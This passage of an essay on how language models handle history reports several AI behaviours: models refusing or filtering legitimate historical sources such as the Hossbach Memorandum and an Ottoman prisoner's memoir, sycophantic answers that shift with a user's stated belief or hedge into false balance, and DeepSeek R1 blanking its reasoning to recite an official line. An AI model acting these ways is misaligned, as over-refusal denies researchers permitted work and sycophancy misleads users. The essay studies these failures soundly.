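Ortu and colleagues describe the jump under revisionist requests as a systemic failure and link it to models' tendency to please users. But obeying an explicit request is different from sycophancy. A teacher might want a Soviet-style press release about Kyshtym for students to critique, and a model that writes one has not misled the teacher. The press release could still mislead later readers who find it with no record of why someone asked for it.

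The requests also combine instructions with factual claims. In one example, the user asks for a post defending a country against "false accusations" about an event. A model that writes the post may be following the instruction, accepting that the accusations are false, or both, and the score doesn't distinguish between these.

### Testing for sycophancy itself

A cleaner test keeps the task the same and changes only what the user appears to believe. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change in the answer caused by the user's stated belief, so a wrong answer the model would have given anyway is just an error. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also requires the model to answer a neutral version of the question correctly first, so that lack of knowledge isn't counted as sycophancy. A researcher could ask a model what happened at Kyshtym, then ask again after remarking that the radiation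 stories always sounded like Western propaganda.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns and found that they were still often sycophantic. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven of them colder towards the user. An archive that runs a chatbot could easily add a similar instruction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that three models were sycophantic more often when the user kept up a mistaken opinion over several rounds than when the user gave it in one.

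The user may not be the cause. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that models give way to any new claim in a prompt, whoever makes it. Its experiments take questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models answer correctly, add a plausible wrong answer, and vary who endorses it and who will see the reply. This matters to historians because, if models do defer to any new claim, a colonial official's report could pull a summary towards the official's view even when the user has no opinion.

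Sycophancy can also look like scholarly caution. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. A sycophantic answer calls the science "complex and still debated" without endorsing the claim, even though the evidence is firmly against it. The same hedge would suit a user who doubts that a genocide took place, and it resembles the false balance that the judges found in HistoricalMisinfo. Models can also be too agreeable when the user gives no hint of an opinion. When given a Polish history exam, they endorsed essay theses they should have opposed.

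### Refusals and filters

Developers' wishes are easiest to see when a model declines to answer. Lorna Waddington gave one system a link to the Hossbach Memorandum, the record of a 1937 meeting at which Hitler told his military chiefs about his plans for expansion. The memorandum was an exhibit at the Nuremberg trials, and undergraduates have studied it for decades. The system replied that it was a language model and did not "have the capacity to help with that". Waddington received a similar reply about the record of Hitler's November 1939 conference. When she asked DeepSeek, a Chinese model, how Chinese regulation shaped its answers, it switched to Mandarin and suggested changing the subject.

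Waddington calls all these cases "governed suppression", but they are not equally good evidence of intent. A company that doesn't want its chatbot to produce Nazi propaganda may install a filter that reacts to Hitler's speeches, without considering evidence from Nuremberg. The Hossbach refusal could even have been a failure to open the link. Neither case suggests that a developer wanted to hide what Hitler planned. DeepSeek's evasion looks more deliberate because the question was about the rules themselves, but it is only one conversation.

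Asking the system for its reasons doesn't establish whose wishes it serves. ChatGPT refused to generate an image of a German soldier in 1940 but agreed to generate one from 1941, the year Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The reason it gave was that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology.

Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, could examine a filter more closely because Google's software reports the scores that lead it to block text. Tekgürler used the memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman subject who spent eleven years as a prisoner of war in Austria and finished writing in 1724. Only one copy of the manuscript survives. Tekgürler asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate 755 sentences one at a time, then retried those it had missed. After both attempts, 174 sentences, or 23%, remained untranslated. The filter had flagged them for one or more of hate speech, harassment, dangerous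 content and sexually explicit content.

The filter was reacting mainly to what Osman Agha described. Ottoman Turkish is extinct and few tools handle it well, so Tekgürler checked whether the language was the problem by running the same test on a German translation of the memoir. Gemini left 19% of the German untranslated.

The filter flagged only one sentence in all four categories, in which a captor beats him and sends him to a blacksmith's workshop for a pair of shackles. The Ottoman word for workshop, *kerhâne*, means a brothel in modern Turkish, which is probably why the filter flagged the sentence as sexually explicit. When Tekgürler turned off the adjustable filters, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge". So the model could interpret the word in context, but the filter had kept the text from reaching it.

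Other blocked sentences were testimony. In one, a speaker accuses a man of violating a young woman who now fears she is pregnant. In another, Osman Agha sees Austrian officers shoot some of their own soldiers for robbing and murdering Muslims, while the rest carry on. A passage that described a fifteen-year-old girl in sexual terms stayed blocked even with the adjustable filters off, and few people would object to a strict rule against such passages. But Gemini also refused to translate a test sentence in which a fifteen-year-old girl reports that she was sexually assaulted.

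Google's engineers built the filters for chat, where a violent sentence might be a threat, but the same filters ran on translation, where the sentence is someone else's account. Nothing in these results suggests that Google was hostile to Ottoman prisoners. The filters still affect sources unevenly, because a victim's testimony tends to contain the words that set them off, while an official report of the same events may not. Tekgürler also points out that a bad translation attracts attention, whereas a program that skips a blocked sentence and continues may leave no sign of the gap. Google has since released several newer versions of Gemini, so the percentages describe the system tested, not current error rates.

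### Censorship by law

In China, the government makes some of developers' choices for them. Rules that took effect in August 2023 ban content that harms the nation's image and require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values." Companies must pass a security assessment before they release a service that could influence public opinion.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered protests, dissidents, ethnic minorities and some historical events. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

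The Chinese and American models differed less clearly in how often they gave false answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American models' range of 6 to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. Users who get a refusal at least know to look elsewhere, but someone who had never heard of Liu would come away from this answer with a false biography.

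Pan and Xu considered whether censored training data alone could explain the refusals, without deliberate restriction by the companies. If so, Chinese models should have refused much less when questioned in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. That second difference also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against a general technical weakness in the Chinese models. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, predated the new rules. These results fit deliberate compliance with the law, but Pan and Xu stress that an observational study can't prove the cause, and that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness.

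Stronger evidence that someone shaped particular answers comes from DeepSeek's R1, which normally writes out its reasoning before it replies. In *R1dacted* (2025), R1 responded to a question about the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement by leaving its reasoning blank and reciting the official position that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. It also left its reasoning blank on a question about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, which it refused to answer. Special training is a more likely explanation than ignorance, which would not account for the missing reasoning.

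A model's refusal rate on one topic is more informative when compared with its rate on others. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how often nineteen models complied with harmless political requests and with requests involving 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the claim that its military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. For ten of the models, compliance was less than ten percentage points lower on the China claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often on those (83%) than on the harmless requests (70%), which suggests that its refusals reflected a general caution about political requests. *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of the low scores of two Chinese laboratories to political censorship.

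Similar caution applies to Russian models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions in Russian about political figures. But some of the answers it counted as refusals, across the models it tested, were only statements that the model did not know the person.

### An encyclopedia with one owner

Outside China, the clearest case of a developer with political aims is Elon Musk's company xAI, which launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia generated by its language model Grok, in October 2025. Musk has called Wikipedia "Wokepedia", and xAI promised to "purge out the propaganda". Grokipedia is also a real attempt at a general history of the world without human editors and their opinions, which is what supporters of the disinterested machine author hope for.

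Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles. About a third of Grokipedia's articles closely resembled Wikipedia's. The rest were longer and harder to read, and had 21 references per thousand words, compared with Wikipedia's 35. These rewritten articles cited news outlets that were, on average, further to the right than those Wikipedia cited, though still mostly left-leaning. The shift to the right was strongest in religion, history, and literature and art. The measure covers only news media, so it would miss a history article that replaced one scholar's book with another's.

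*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that the two encyclopedias describe largely the same actors and relationships in articles on politics and conspiracy theories, but that Grokipedia uses more moralising language and emphasises conflict more.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four language models to rate the neutrality of articles about 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians on the economic right and was harder on social liberals, whom Wikipedia favoured. Even Grok, one of the four models, rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though by the smallest margin. The models had very different standards, with DeepSeek rating 87% of all the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, so their agreement that Grokipedia is more biased is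 more convincing than the percentages.

None of this shows that Musk ordered the slant. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) examines biographies of American politicians, from Andrew Jackson to the present Congress, for favouritism. It uses a program that estimates from each sentence whether the writer seems to support conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans had a biography that sounded more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats, which looks like simple bias towards one party.

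The pattern looked more complicated when Koch and Posztos compared the biographies with the voting records of 1,022 members of Congress. On both sites, the more conservative a politician's votes, the more conservative the biography sounded, but the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians' biographies to the left and conservatives' to the right. Koch and Posztos then looked at 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000. Their biographies had shifted to the right by 0.172 on the program's scale, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without the committee's money. The difference could easily be due to chance.

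Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If so, the fault resembles sycophancy, but it favours the person being written about instead of the user. However, the program can't reliably distinguish taking a side from describing someone's position, and a biography of a strong conservative has more conservative positions to describe. The test of Musk's influence makes it unlikely that Grok's biographies strongly favour his chosen candidates, but it can't show whether xAI's instructions caused the general shift to the right that remained after Koch and Posztos accounted for ideology.

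Wikipedia, a convenient standard of comparison, isn't neutral either. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compared its language editions and found that the Russian one omitted Soviet deportations, and that the Turkish one dwelt far more than the Romanian on the cruelty of Vlad the Impaler. Editors can slant an article even in neutral language by citing only their own country's historians. But on Wikipedia, other people can see the edits and dispute them. Koch and Posztos report that Grokipedia has not reviewed users' suggested corrections since about April 2026.

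### Influence without an order

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's home region affects its training data, languages and moderation rules all at once, which makes it difficult to trace a slant to one cause. A government can also influence models that it has no power over. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese web text of the kind developers use for training. They found passages that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or selected in more than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, which was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%.

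Researchers gave Llama 2, an American model with little Chinese in its training data, extra training on state-scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news about similar events had a weaker effect, so the scripts themselves made a difference.

Commercial models showed a pattern consistent with this. GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models questioned in that language gave more favourable answers about the government where the state had more control over the media. This is only a correlation. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been largely unintentional, since the Chinese state wrote its scripts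 for newspaper readers and developers collected them along with everything else. Filtering them out would be difficult because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were elsewhere on the web, where little distinguishes them from ordinary people's writing.

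## Which records survive, get digitised and reach a model?

State-scripted Chinese news got into training data because somebody wrote it, copies stayed online, and developers collected them. An event reaches a model's training data only if someone writes it down, the record is kept and digitised, and a developer includes the digital copy. Most past events drop out at one of these steps. Writing and keeping match the first two of Trouillot's four moments, while digitising and inclusion in training data came with computers.

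### How modest gaps multiply

Take the rate at each filter to be the share of records that pass it, out of those that passed the one before. The chance that an event reaches the model is then the product of the four rates:

P = p(written down) × p(kept) × p(digitised) × p(included)

The table uses invented rates for two groups of people.

| | Written down | Kept | Digitised | Included | Reaches the model |
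|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Group B | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| A divided by B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 80 |

Group A does at most four times as well as group B at any single filter, but by the end its events are eighty times as likely to reach the model. This gap can arise without anyone intending it, and fixing one filter would leave much of it in place. If libraries scanned both groups' papers at the same rate, group A's events would still be twenty times as likely to reach the model.

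Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct the imbalance. Suppose each group lived through 100,000 events, and the model learns from 8,000 records of group A and 100 of group B. If libraries scan twice as much of everything, the totals become 16,000 and 200. The extra hundred records could be valuable to a historian of group B, but the group still supplies only one record in 81.

In survey statistics, the standard correction for uneven sampling is to weight each record by 1/p, where p is its chance of being in the sample. Each record of group A would count 12.5 times and each record of group B 1,000 times, which brings both groups back to 100,000. A developer could approximate this by showing the model group B's records more often during training.

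The correction works only if the developer knows the rates. If group B's true rate were 0.2% and the developer believed it was 0.1%, the group would get twice its proper weight. The large weights are also risky because one forged or atypical letter from group B would count as much as eighty records from group A.

Reweighting cannot help where p is zero, because there are no records to reweight. Suppose half of group B had a rate of 0.2% and the other half left no records at all, perhaps because they could not write and no official noticed them. The model would still receive 100 records, and the weights would still bring the total to 100,000, so the result would look correct even though every record described the first half.

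### What people write down

The first rate is the hardest to measure, because it requires counting what nobody recorded. Batavia, now Jakarta, was the Dutch East India Company's headquarters in Asia. According to Luthra and colleagues, about half its population was enslaved in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and about 7% was European in 1680. Yet the colonial archive contains hardly any records made by colonised and enslaved people themselves.

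They do appear in records that other people made. Batavia's notaries had to serve everyone, including the enslaved, and most of the individuals in their files belonged to the Asian underclass. For a history of the revolt that began in 1763 in Berbice, a Dutch colony in South America, Marjoleine Kars used 900 testimonies that enslaved people gave under interrogation. They spoke under pressure, but their testimonies still contain personal experiences. How often people were recorded therefore depended on the event as well as the person, because debts, sales and rebellions were written down and an ordinary day's work usually was not.

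### What survives

Historians can sometimes estimate the second rate from the survivors alone. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) did this in *Forgotten Books* for medieval stories of heroes and knights, such as the romances about King Arthur, in six languages. Many of the manuscripts ended up as scrap. Bookbinders cut parchment into strips to strengthen the spines of other books, and a piece of one manuscript stiffened a bishop's mitre. Treating the stories that remain as typical of what medieval people wrote is an error called survivorship bias.

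The method comes from ecology. Ecologists who survey a forest know that they have missed some species, and they estimate how many from the species they saw only once or twice. Kestemont and colleagues treated each story as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. If f₁ stories survive in exactly one manuscript and f₂ in exactly two, the estimated number that survive in none is:

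f₀ = f₁² / (2f₂)

If many stories survive in only one manuscript and few in two, many others have probably lost every copy. Squaring the number of stories with one surviving copy and dividing by twice the number with two gives an estimate of how many were lost. This formula is exact for expected numbers if each story leaves λ surviving copies on average and chance alone decides which copies survive. With S stories, the expected numbers with zero, one and two copies are then Se^(−λ), Sλe^(−λ) and Sλ²e^(−λ)/2, and the square of the second divided by twice the third equals the first. If some stories were more likely to survive than others, the true loss is greater, so the formula gives a minimum.

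Of the 799 stories that survive, 326 exist in one manuscript and 143 in two. The formula gives about 372 lost stories and an original total of about 1,170, so roughly 68% survive. Individual manuscripts survived at a much lower rate, estimated at 9% by an extension of the method, or 3,648 out of some 40,600. Book historians had earlier estimated about 7% by checking which books in medieval library catalogues still exist, and the agreement between two different methods makes both more believable.

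The share of stories that survived ranged from 39% in English to 81% in Irish. More than three times as many French manuscripts survive as Irish ones, but only 54% of the French stories do. French copies were concentrated on popular works, leaving many other stories with few copies, while Irish copies were spread more evenly. A large surviving collection can therefore cover a smaller share of what once existed than a small one, which is a reason not to judge training data by its size.

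These estimates give the number of lost stories, about 110 in English, but not their plots, so no model can learn from them. The estimates also leave out stories that people told aloud but never wrote down.

### Which newspapers got scanned

Historians can measure the third filter for Victorian newspapers because publishers listed the papers at the time. Charles Mitchell's *Newspaper Press Directory*, a guide for advertisers, gave each paper's price, district and declared politics. In *Bias and representativeness in digitized newspaper collections* (2022), Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues introduced a way to check digitised newspapers for hidden biases and tried it on an early collection of provincial papers. They applied it in *Whose news?* (2025) to the British Newspaper Archive as it stood in 2021, when it held about 1,600 titles and 150 billion words.

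By one estimate, around 20% of the newspaper titles once printed in Britain had been digitised. The share falls almost continuously from about 1860, because the press grew faster than the digitised sample. For nearly the whole period, Liberal papers' share of the digitised collection is about ten percentage points higher than their share of the press directories. Conservative papers are also over-represented, but by less. Papers that called themselves neutral or independent are under-represented, generally by around five points.

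Those gaps are small beside the 80% of titles that are missing altogether, but they could still distort a history of the period. Neutral and independent papers together were the largest group by the 1890s, although most accounts of the Victorian press stress party politics. Early digitisation projects concentrated on openly political papers. The scans would therefore tend to give a model more evidence for the usual account than the full range of papers would.

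The directory is incomplete, since Mitchell did not list several suffragette publications that the digital archive now includes. Among the digitised papers, Beelen and colleagues noticed that errors from optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a picture of a page into text, were much more common in cheap newspapers than in expensive ones, perhaps because of the paper and ink.

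There is also no neutral answer to what a fair collection would contain. A collection that matched the directories exactly could have almost no Radical papers, because few existed, although working people were most of the population. Giving every political label an equal share would greatly exaggerate some small groups. Beelen and colleagues suggest a compromise that turns the count c of each label into a weight:

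c / (N + kc)

N is the total number of titles, and k is a penalty that the researcher chooses. With 1,000 titles, of which 400 are Liberal and 10 Radical, the Liberal papers have forty times the weight of the Radical ones before any penalty. A penalty of 10 reduces that to about nine times. The right penalty depends on how much a researcher thinks a minority view should count, which can't be determined from data. Beelen and colleagues use the weights mainly for diagnosis, but suggest that the weights could also help libraries choose what to scan next. They acknowledge that some perspectives are absent from the archive, so more scanning can't supply them.

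Libraries have begun to correct the gaps that come from choosing what to digitise. In *Over half of a million pages of historical newspapers now openly available*, Living with Machines, a project that worked with the British Library, reports that it gave priority to papers from industrial areas that the British Newspaper Archive had under-represented.

### Historians use the same scans

Human historians also depend on what libraries have digitised. In *Illusionary Order* (2013), Ian Milligan counted how often Canadian history dissertations mentioned particular newspapers before and after the *Toronto Star* and the *Globe and Mail* became searchable online in 2002. The 67 dissertations from 1998 mentioned the *Star* 74 times, and the 69 from 2010 mentioned it 753 times. Mentions of the *Montreal Gazette*, which had no comparable database, rose only from 136 to 162, and those of the *Toronto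 Telegram* fell from 31 to 19.

A single dissertation about the press can distort a year's total. In 2008, one supplied more than half the mentions of the *Globe and Mail*. Milligan therefore removed the most extreme 10% of the data, and the pattern remained. The pattern is hard to explain except by convenience, since the *Star* had not become ten times more important to Canadian history. Historians rarely told their readers about the change. Milligan argues in a later book, *The Transformation of Historical Research in the Digital Age* (2022), that it affects all historians, not only those who call themselves digital historians.

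Search has also helped historians find things they would otherwise have missed. In *The Transnational and the Text-Searchable* (2016), Lara Putnam describes finding Caribbean tours by the troupes of a showman named Benbow, which had not appeared in any history of American music. Before newspapers were searchable, looking for him in several countries would have meant expensive trips with little reason to expect a result.

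But Putnam warns that rural people, illiterate people and people who stayed where they were born "stand in the shadows that digitized sources cast". Newspapers make up much of the searchable material, so the people who wrote, read and argued in them become much easier to find. Historians may then credit those people with causing events mainly because they are visible. Search also hides how rare a thing was. Someone who pages through a year of a newspaper to find three mentions of a strike also learns what else worried its readers, but a search returns only the three mentions.

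### Web pages disappear too

A record that begins as a web page needs no scanning, but somebody still has to keep it. Common Crawl, an organisation that repeatedly copies large parts of the web, makes its files available to anyone. It lists training collections that Google, Meta and others have built from these files.

No crawl copies everything. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, estimated how much one crawl misses by comparing fifteen crawls of German university websites from 2013 to 2021. They modelled the share of one crawl's addresses that turns up in another crawl t years later as:

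cαᵗ

Here c is the share of available addresses that a single crawl captures, and α is the share that lasts a year. The overlap between two crawls shrank steadily as the time between them grew, which gave an α of 0.73. Extending that trend back to two crawls made at the same moment gave an overlap of 46%, so each crawl captures about 46% of the available addresses (c = 0.46). Repeated crawls capture more, but 27% of addresses disappear each year, and some will go before any crawler reaches them. Crawlers also tend to find pages that many others link to, so an obscure page has a lower-than-average chance of being captured.

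Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) checked nearly a million pages that Common Crawl had captured between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter were gone, including 38% of those from 2013. Pew also followed almost five million Twitter posts from spring 2023 for up to three months. By the end, 18% were no longer public, but the figure was more than 40% for posts in Turkish and Arabic. A historian of Turkey who collected Turkish posts from that spring a few months later would have missed far more of them than the overall rate suggests.

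Web archives have saved some of these pages. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked 5.4 million addresses from Pew's data against the Wayback Machine and found copies of more than half the dead ones. About one address in ten had neither a live page nor a copy there. Pew's sample of general pages has its own survivorship bias, because it could include only pages that Common Crawl had already captured. A model may also have learned from a captured page that its user can no longer open, which makes the model's work harder to check.

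The archives with the most carefully described records may now be harder to reach for crawlers, the bots that collect text for AI companies. In *Archaeology in the AI Era*, Kansa (2026), who runs the technology for Open Context, a non-profit that publishes archaeological data, says he spent about a week setting up defences against them. He cites a 2025 report that such traffic had disrupted or slowed 70% of academic repositories. He worries mainly that the defences get in the way of human readers. The defences could also keep well-documented evidence out of training data while leaving in the many websites that repeat it badly.

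### What goes into the training data

Estimates of how much of the web is in English vary widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0%. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, estimates that about 20% of web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese. Part of the difference is that W3Techs counts websites, while OBDILCI counts pages, including translated versions on multilingual sites. Since estimates for the web's most studied language differ by more than a factor of two, developers are unlikely to know the shares of smaller languages well enough to correct for them.

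Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* uses Common Crawl's figures for 2026 to list 122 languages, each with less than a thousandth of its pages. The number of speakers is much less certain, because Keenable found estimates for only seven of the languages. Common Crawl acknowledges that it has too much English, and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to help find more websites.

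Correcting for place is even harder. Common Crawl can assign a page to a continent if its address ends in a national or regional code, but not if it ends in .com or .net. A page about a Kenyan village may also have been written in London. Without knowing where pages come from, nobody can calculate how much weight to give Kenya's.

Much of the openly available text for older history comes from a few libraries. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) presents 983,004 out-of-copyright volumes from Harvard Library, which began scanning its books with Google in 2006. They contain 242 billion tokens, the short pieces of text from which a model learns. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) assembled about 54 billion tokens to train a model only on English text from 1700 to 1913. Of these tokens, 97.7% came from the Harvard collection, 1.7% from British Library books and 0.4% from debates in the British Parliament.

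Almost everything that model could learn about the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries therefore came from books acquired by one American university, Harvard. Its library is enormous, so it is a better base than most single collections. But a will, a plantation ledger or a prisoner's testimony could reach the model only if someone had printed it in a book. Adding another university's books would bring in many new titles but still leave out records that were never printed in one.

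Language and copyright narrow the choice further. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of text that developers can use freely, includes only the English titles from Project Gutenberg, a library of free digital books, and more than 130,000 English books from the Library of Congress. American books published in 1929 or later were still mostly under copyright when the collection's developers wrote their rules, so the developers used earlier ones. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) also reports that some developers strongly prefer more recent texts, because historical ones can reflect cultures very different from today's. This preference makes sense for a general assistant, but it reduces the share of text written by people who lived through the events a historian asks about.

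### What a visit to a paper archive can change

A historian who travels to an archive can bypass the last two filters by reading documents that nobody has scanned. A model by itself can bypass only the last one, when retrieval supplies it with digitised records that were not in its training data. If the historian photographs the unscanned documents, the model can read those too.

Historians who travel to archives can find records that only seemed lost, though not ones that were destroyed. Kestemont and colleagues distinguish manuscripts that no longer exist from those that nobody has found, perhaps because of poor cataloguing. Other copies may also exist elsewhere. The Dutch National Archives have digitised their East India Company wills, but a much larger set of copies is in Jakarta. If nobody wrote an event down, a historian can sometimes still interview people who remember it, but nobody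 who remembers Batavia in 1680 is still alive.

Historians who work through paper records also learn things they weren't looking for. Putnam points out that someone looking for grain prices in a national archive used to have to read about taxes and political conflict along the way, and so learned what else might have affected the prices. In The New York Times' *A.I. Is Poised to Rewrite History. Literally*, she compares the current change to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency for work that technology can't speed up to become relatively more expensive as other work becomes more productive. Historians can still spend a month in a provincial archive without knowing whether they will find anything to publish. As searching gets faster, that month becomes harder to justify, so historians are less likely to study people whose records exist only on paper.

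## How well do models know the history of neglected people and places?

A model may fail to answer a question about a record even if the record survived, was digitised and entered the model's training data. When a model answers from memory, it has no document to consult, so its answer depends on how well it learned the fact in training. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and the paper found evidence that this relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare ("long-tail") facts, but the paper estimated that the models of the time would have had to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions that few documents covered.

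### Why repetition matters so much

A simplified calculation shows how rare facts can suffer out of proportion to their rarity. Suppose that a model gives the correct name a score z, and that its probability of producing the name is p = σ(z), where σ is the function that turns reward scores into probabilities. Each time the fact comes up in training, the program raises the score a little:

z → z + η(1 − p)

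Here η sets the step size. If p starts at 0.1% and η is 0.1, two mentions raise p only to 0.12%. Ten mentions raise it to 0.3%, fifty to about 12%, and a hundred to about 70%. A general with a hundred mentions has fifty times as many as a colonel with two, roughly the ratio between Fressinet and Sans Souci in the Rochambeau papers. But the model is more than 500 times as likely to answer correctly when asked for the general's name as when asked for the colonel's.

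Real models store many facts in the same numbers, so text about one event can help or disturb the recall of another, and a large model may need far fewer repetitions. The calculation also leaves out competing names. If the right name stays improbable, the model will probably produce a different one, and names that often appear in similar sentences are more likely to be produced. Unless later training has taught the model to answer "I don't know," it may respond to a question about an obscure person with an answer about a famous one.

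### Stored but out of reach

The best recent models struggle with rare facts partly because they have trouble recalling what they have already learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the statement or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two followed the article's order, and two reversed it by asking for the subject instead of the object. The model had to answer all four correctly more than half the time.

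Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all facts it recalled, about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. Most of that gap comes from recall. When the model reasoned before answering, the gap in recall shrank from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

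GPT-5 also recalled fewer of its stored facts when questions reversed the article's order (74%) than when they followed it (82.9%). Reversing the order did not lower scores on multiple-choice questions, where the model only had to recognise the answer. The difficulty with recall could affect people whom sources mention only in passing. The enslaved people in the Dutch East India Company wills, for example, appear in sentences about their owners. A model that had learned from such a sentence might answer a question about the owner but fail to produce the enslaved person's name, even if it could pick that name from a list.

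All these facts came from Wikipedia, so even the least visited pages cover subjects that somebody thought deserved an article. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested a small open model, Gemma 4 12B, on a much larger set of facts. Even with reasoning, the model did not know 75% of the facts in English or 79% in Arabic. Reasoning raised the share it knew from 10.0% to 11.7% in English and from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic. Reasoning may help a model recall facts it has learned, but it does little for facts the model never learned.

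A model can also recall one account of a disputed fact and omit the other. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions to which web documents give different answers, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They kept a question only if independent sources supported each answer. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions, gave only one to 45.3%, and failed on 2.4%.

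Models were more likely to recall something correct when more documents supported the common account, and more likely to give both accounts when more documents supported the rarer one. Pan and colleagues counted documents in a public collection, because developers rarely disclose their training data, so these findings are only associations. The rarer account may also be a mistake, in which case leaving it out does little harm. But the same mechanism would work against a village's account of a massacre if the army's version appeared in a hundred times as many documents.

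### A test of 600 societies

In 2024, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues tested seven models specifically on history in *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. They drew their questions from the Seshat Global History Databank, which records what scholars know about past societies on every inhabited continent. The test used about 36,000 data points on 600 societies, mostly from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution.

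Each question was about whether a society had a feature, such as writing, in a given period, and the model chose from "present", "inferred present", "inferred absent" and "absent". "Absent" means evidence points to the society lacking the feature. "Inferred absent" means direct evidence is sparse or missing, but indirect evidence suggests the society lacked it.

This distinction matters because a missing record is only weak evidence that something didn't exist. Suppose that excavators find no writing at a site where bark or palm leaves would have rotted. If a model answers "absent", it treats a gap in the surviving evidence as a fact about the people who lived there. "Inferred absent" draws the same conclusion but shows that it is an inference and could be wrong. A model that confuses the two will tend to describe societies with poor records as societies that lacked laws, schools or writing.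 The databank also marks some features as unknown, but the test left those out, so it could not show whether a model would answer "unknown" when nobody knows.

Hauser and colleagues scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on the four answers. A program that always chose "present" would be right for 47% of the data points, but its balanced accuracy would be only 25%, the same as for random guessing. The models scored from 33.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 46.0% (GPT-4 Turbo).

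A score can be rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect performance earns 1:

(score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

Adjusted so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.28 on the four-way test. On a version that used only "present" and "absent", it got 60.0% right against 50% for guessing, an adjusted score of 0.20. Removing the distinction between evidence and inference therefore didn't improve its score, so that distinction was probably not the main obstacle. The model also seems to have lacked much of the underlying knowledge.

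The stronger models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-4 Turbo scored 38.0% and 42.6% there, compared with 44.4% for Europe and 49.2% for Latin America. It also scored 55.3% on the period from 8000 to 6000 BCE but only 38.7% on the centuries after 1500 CE. The amount of writing about a place or period can't be all that matters, because Europe and the recent past would then have been easiest. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models do better with the limited knowledge of early periods than with the complexity of later ones. A model may also do well on the Neolithic by answering that most of the institutions in question were absent.

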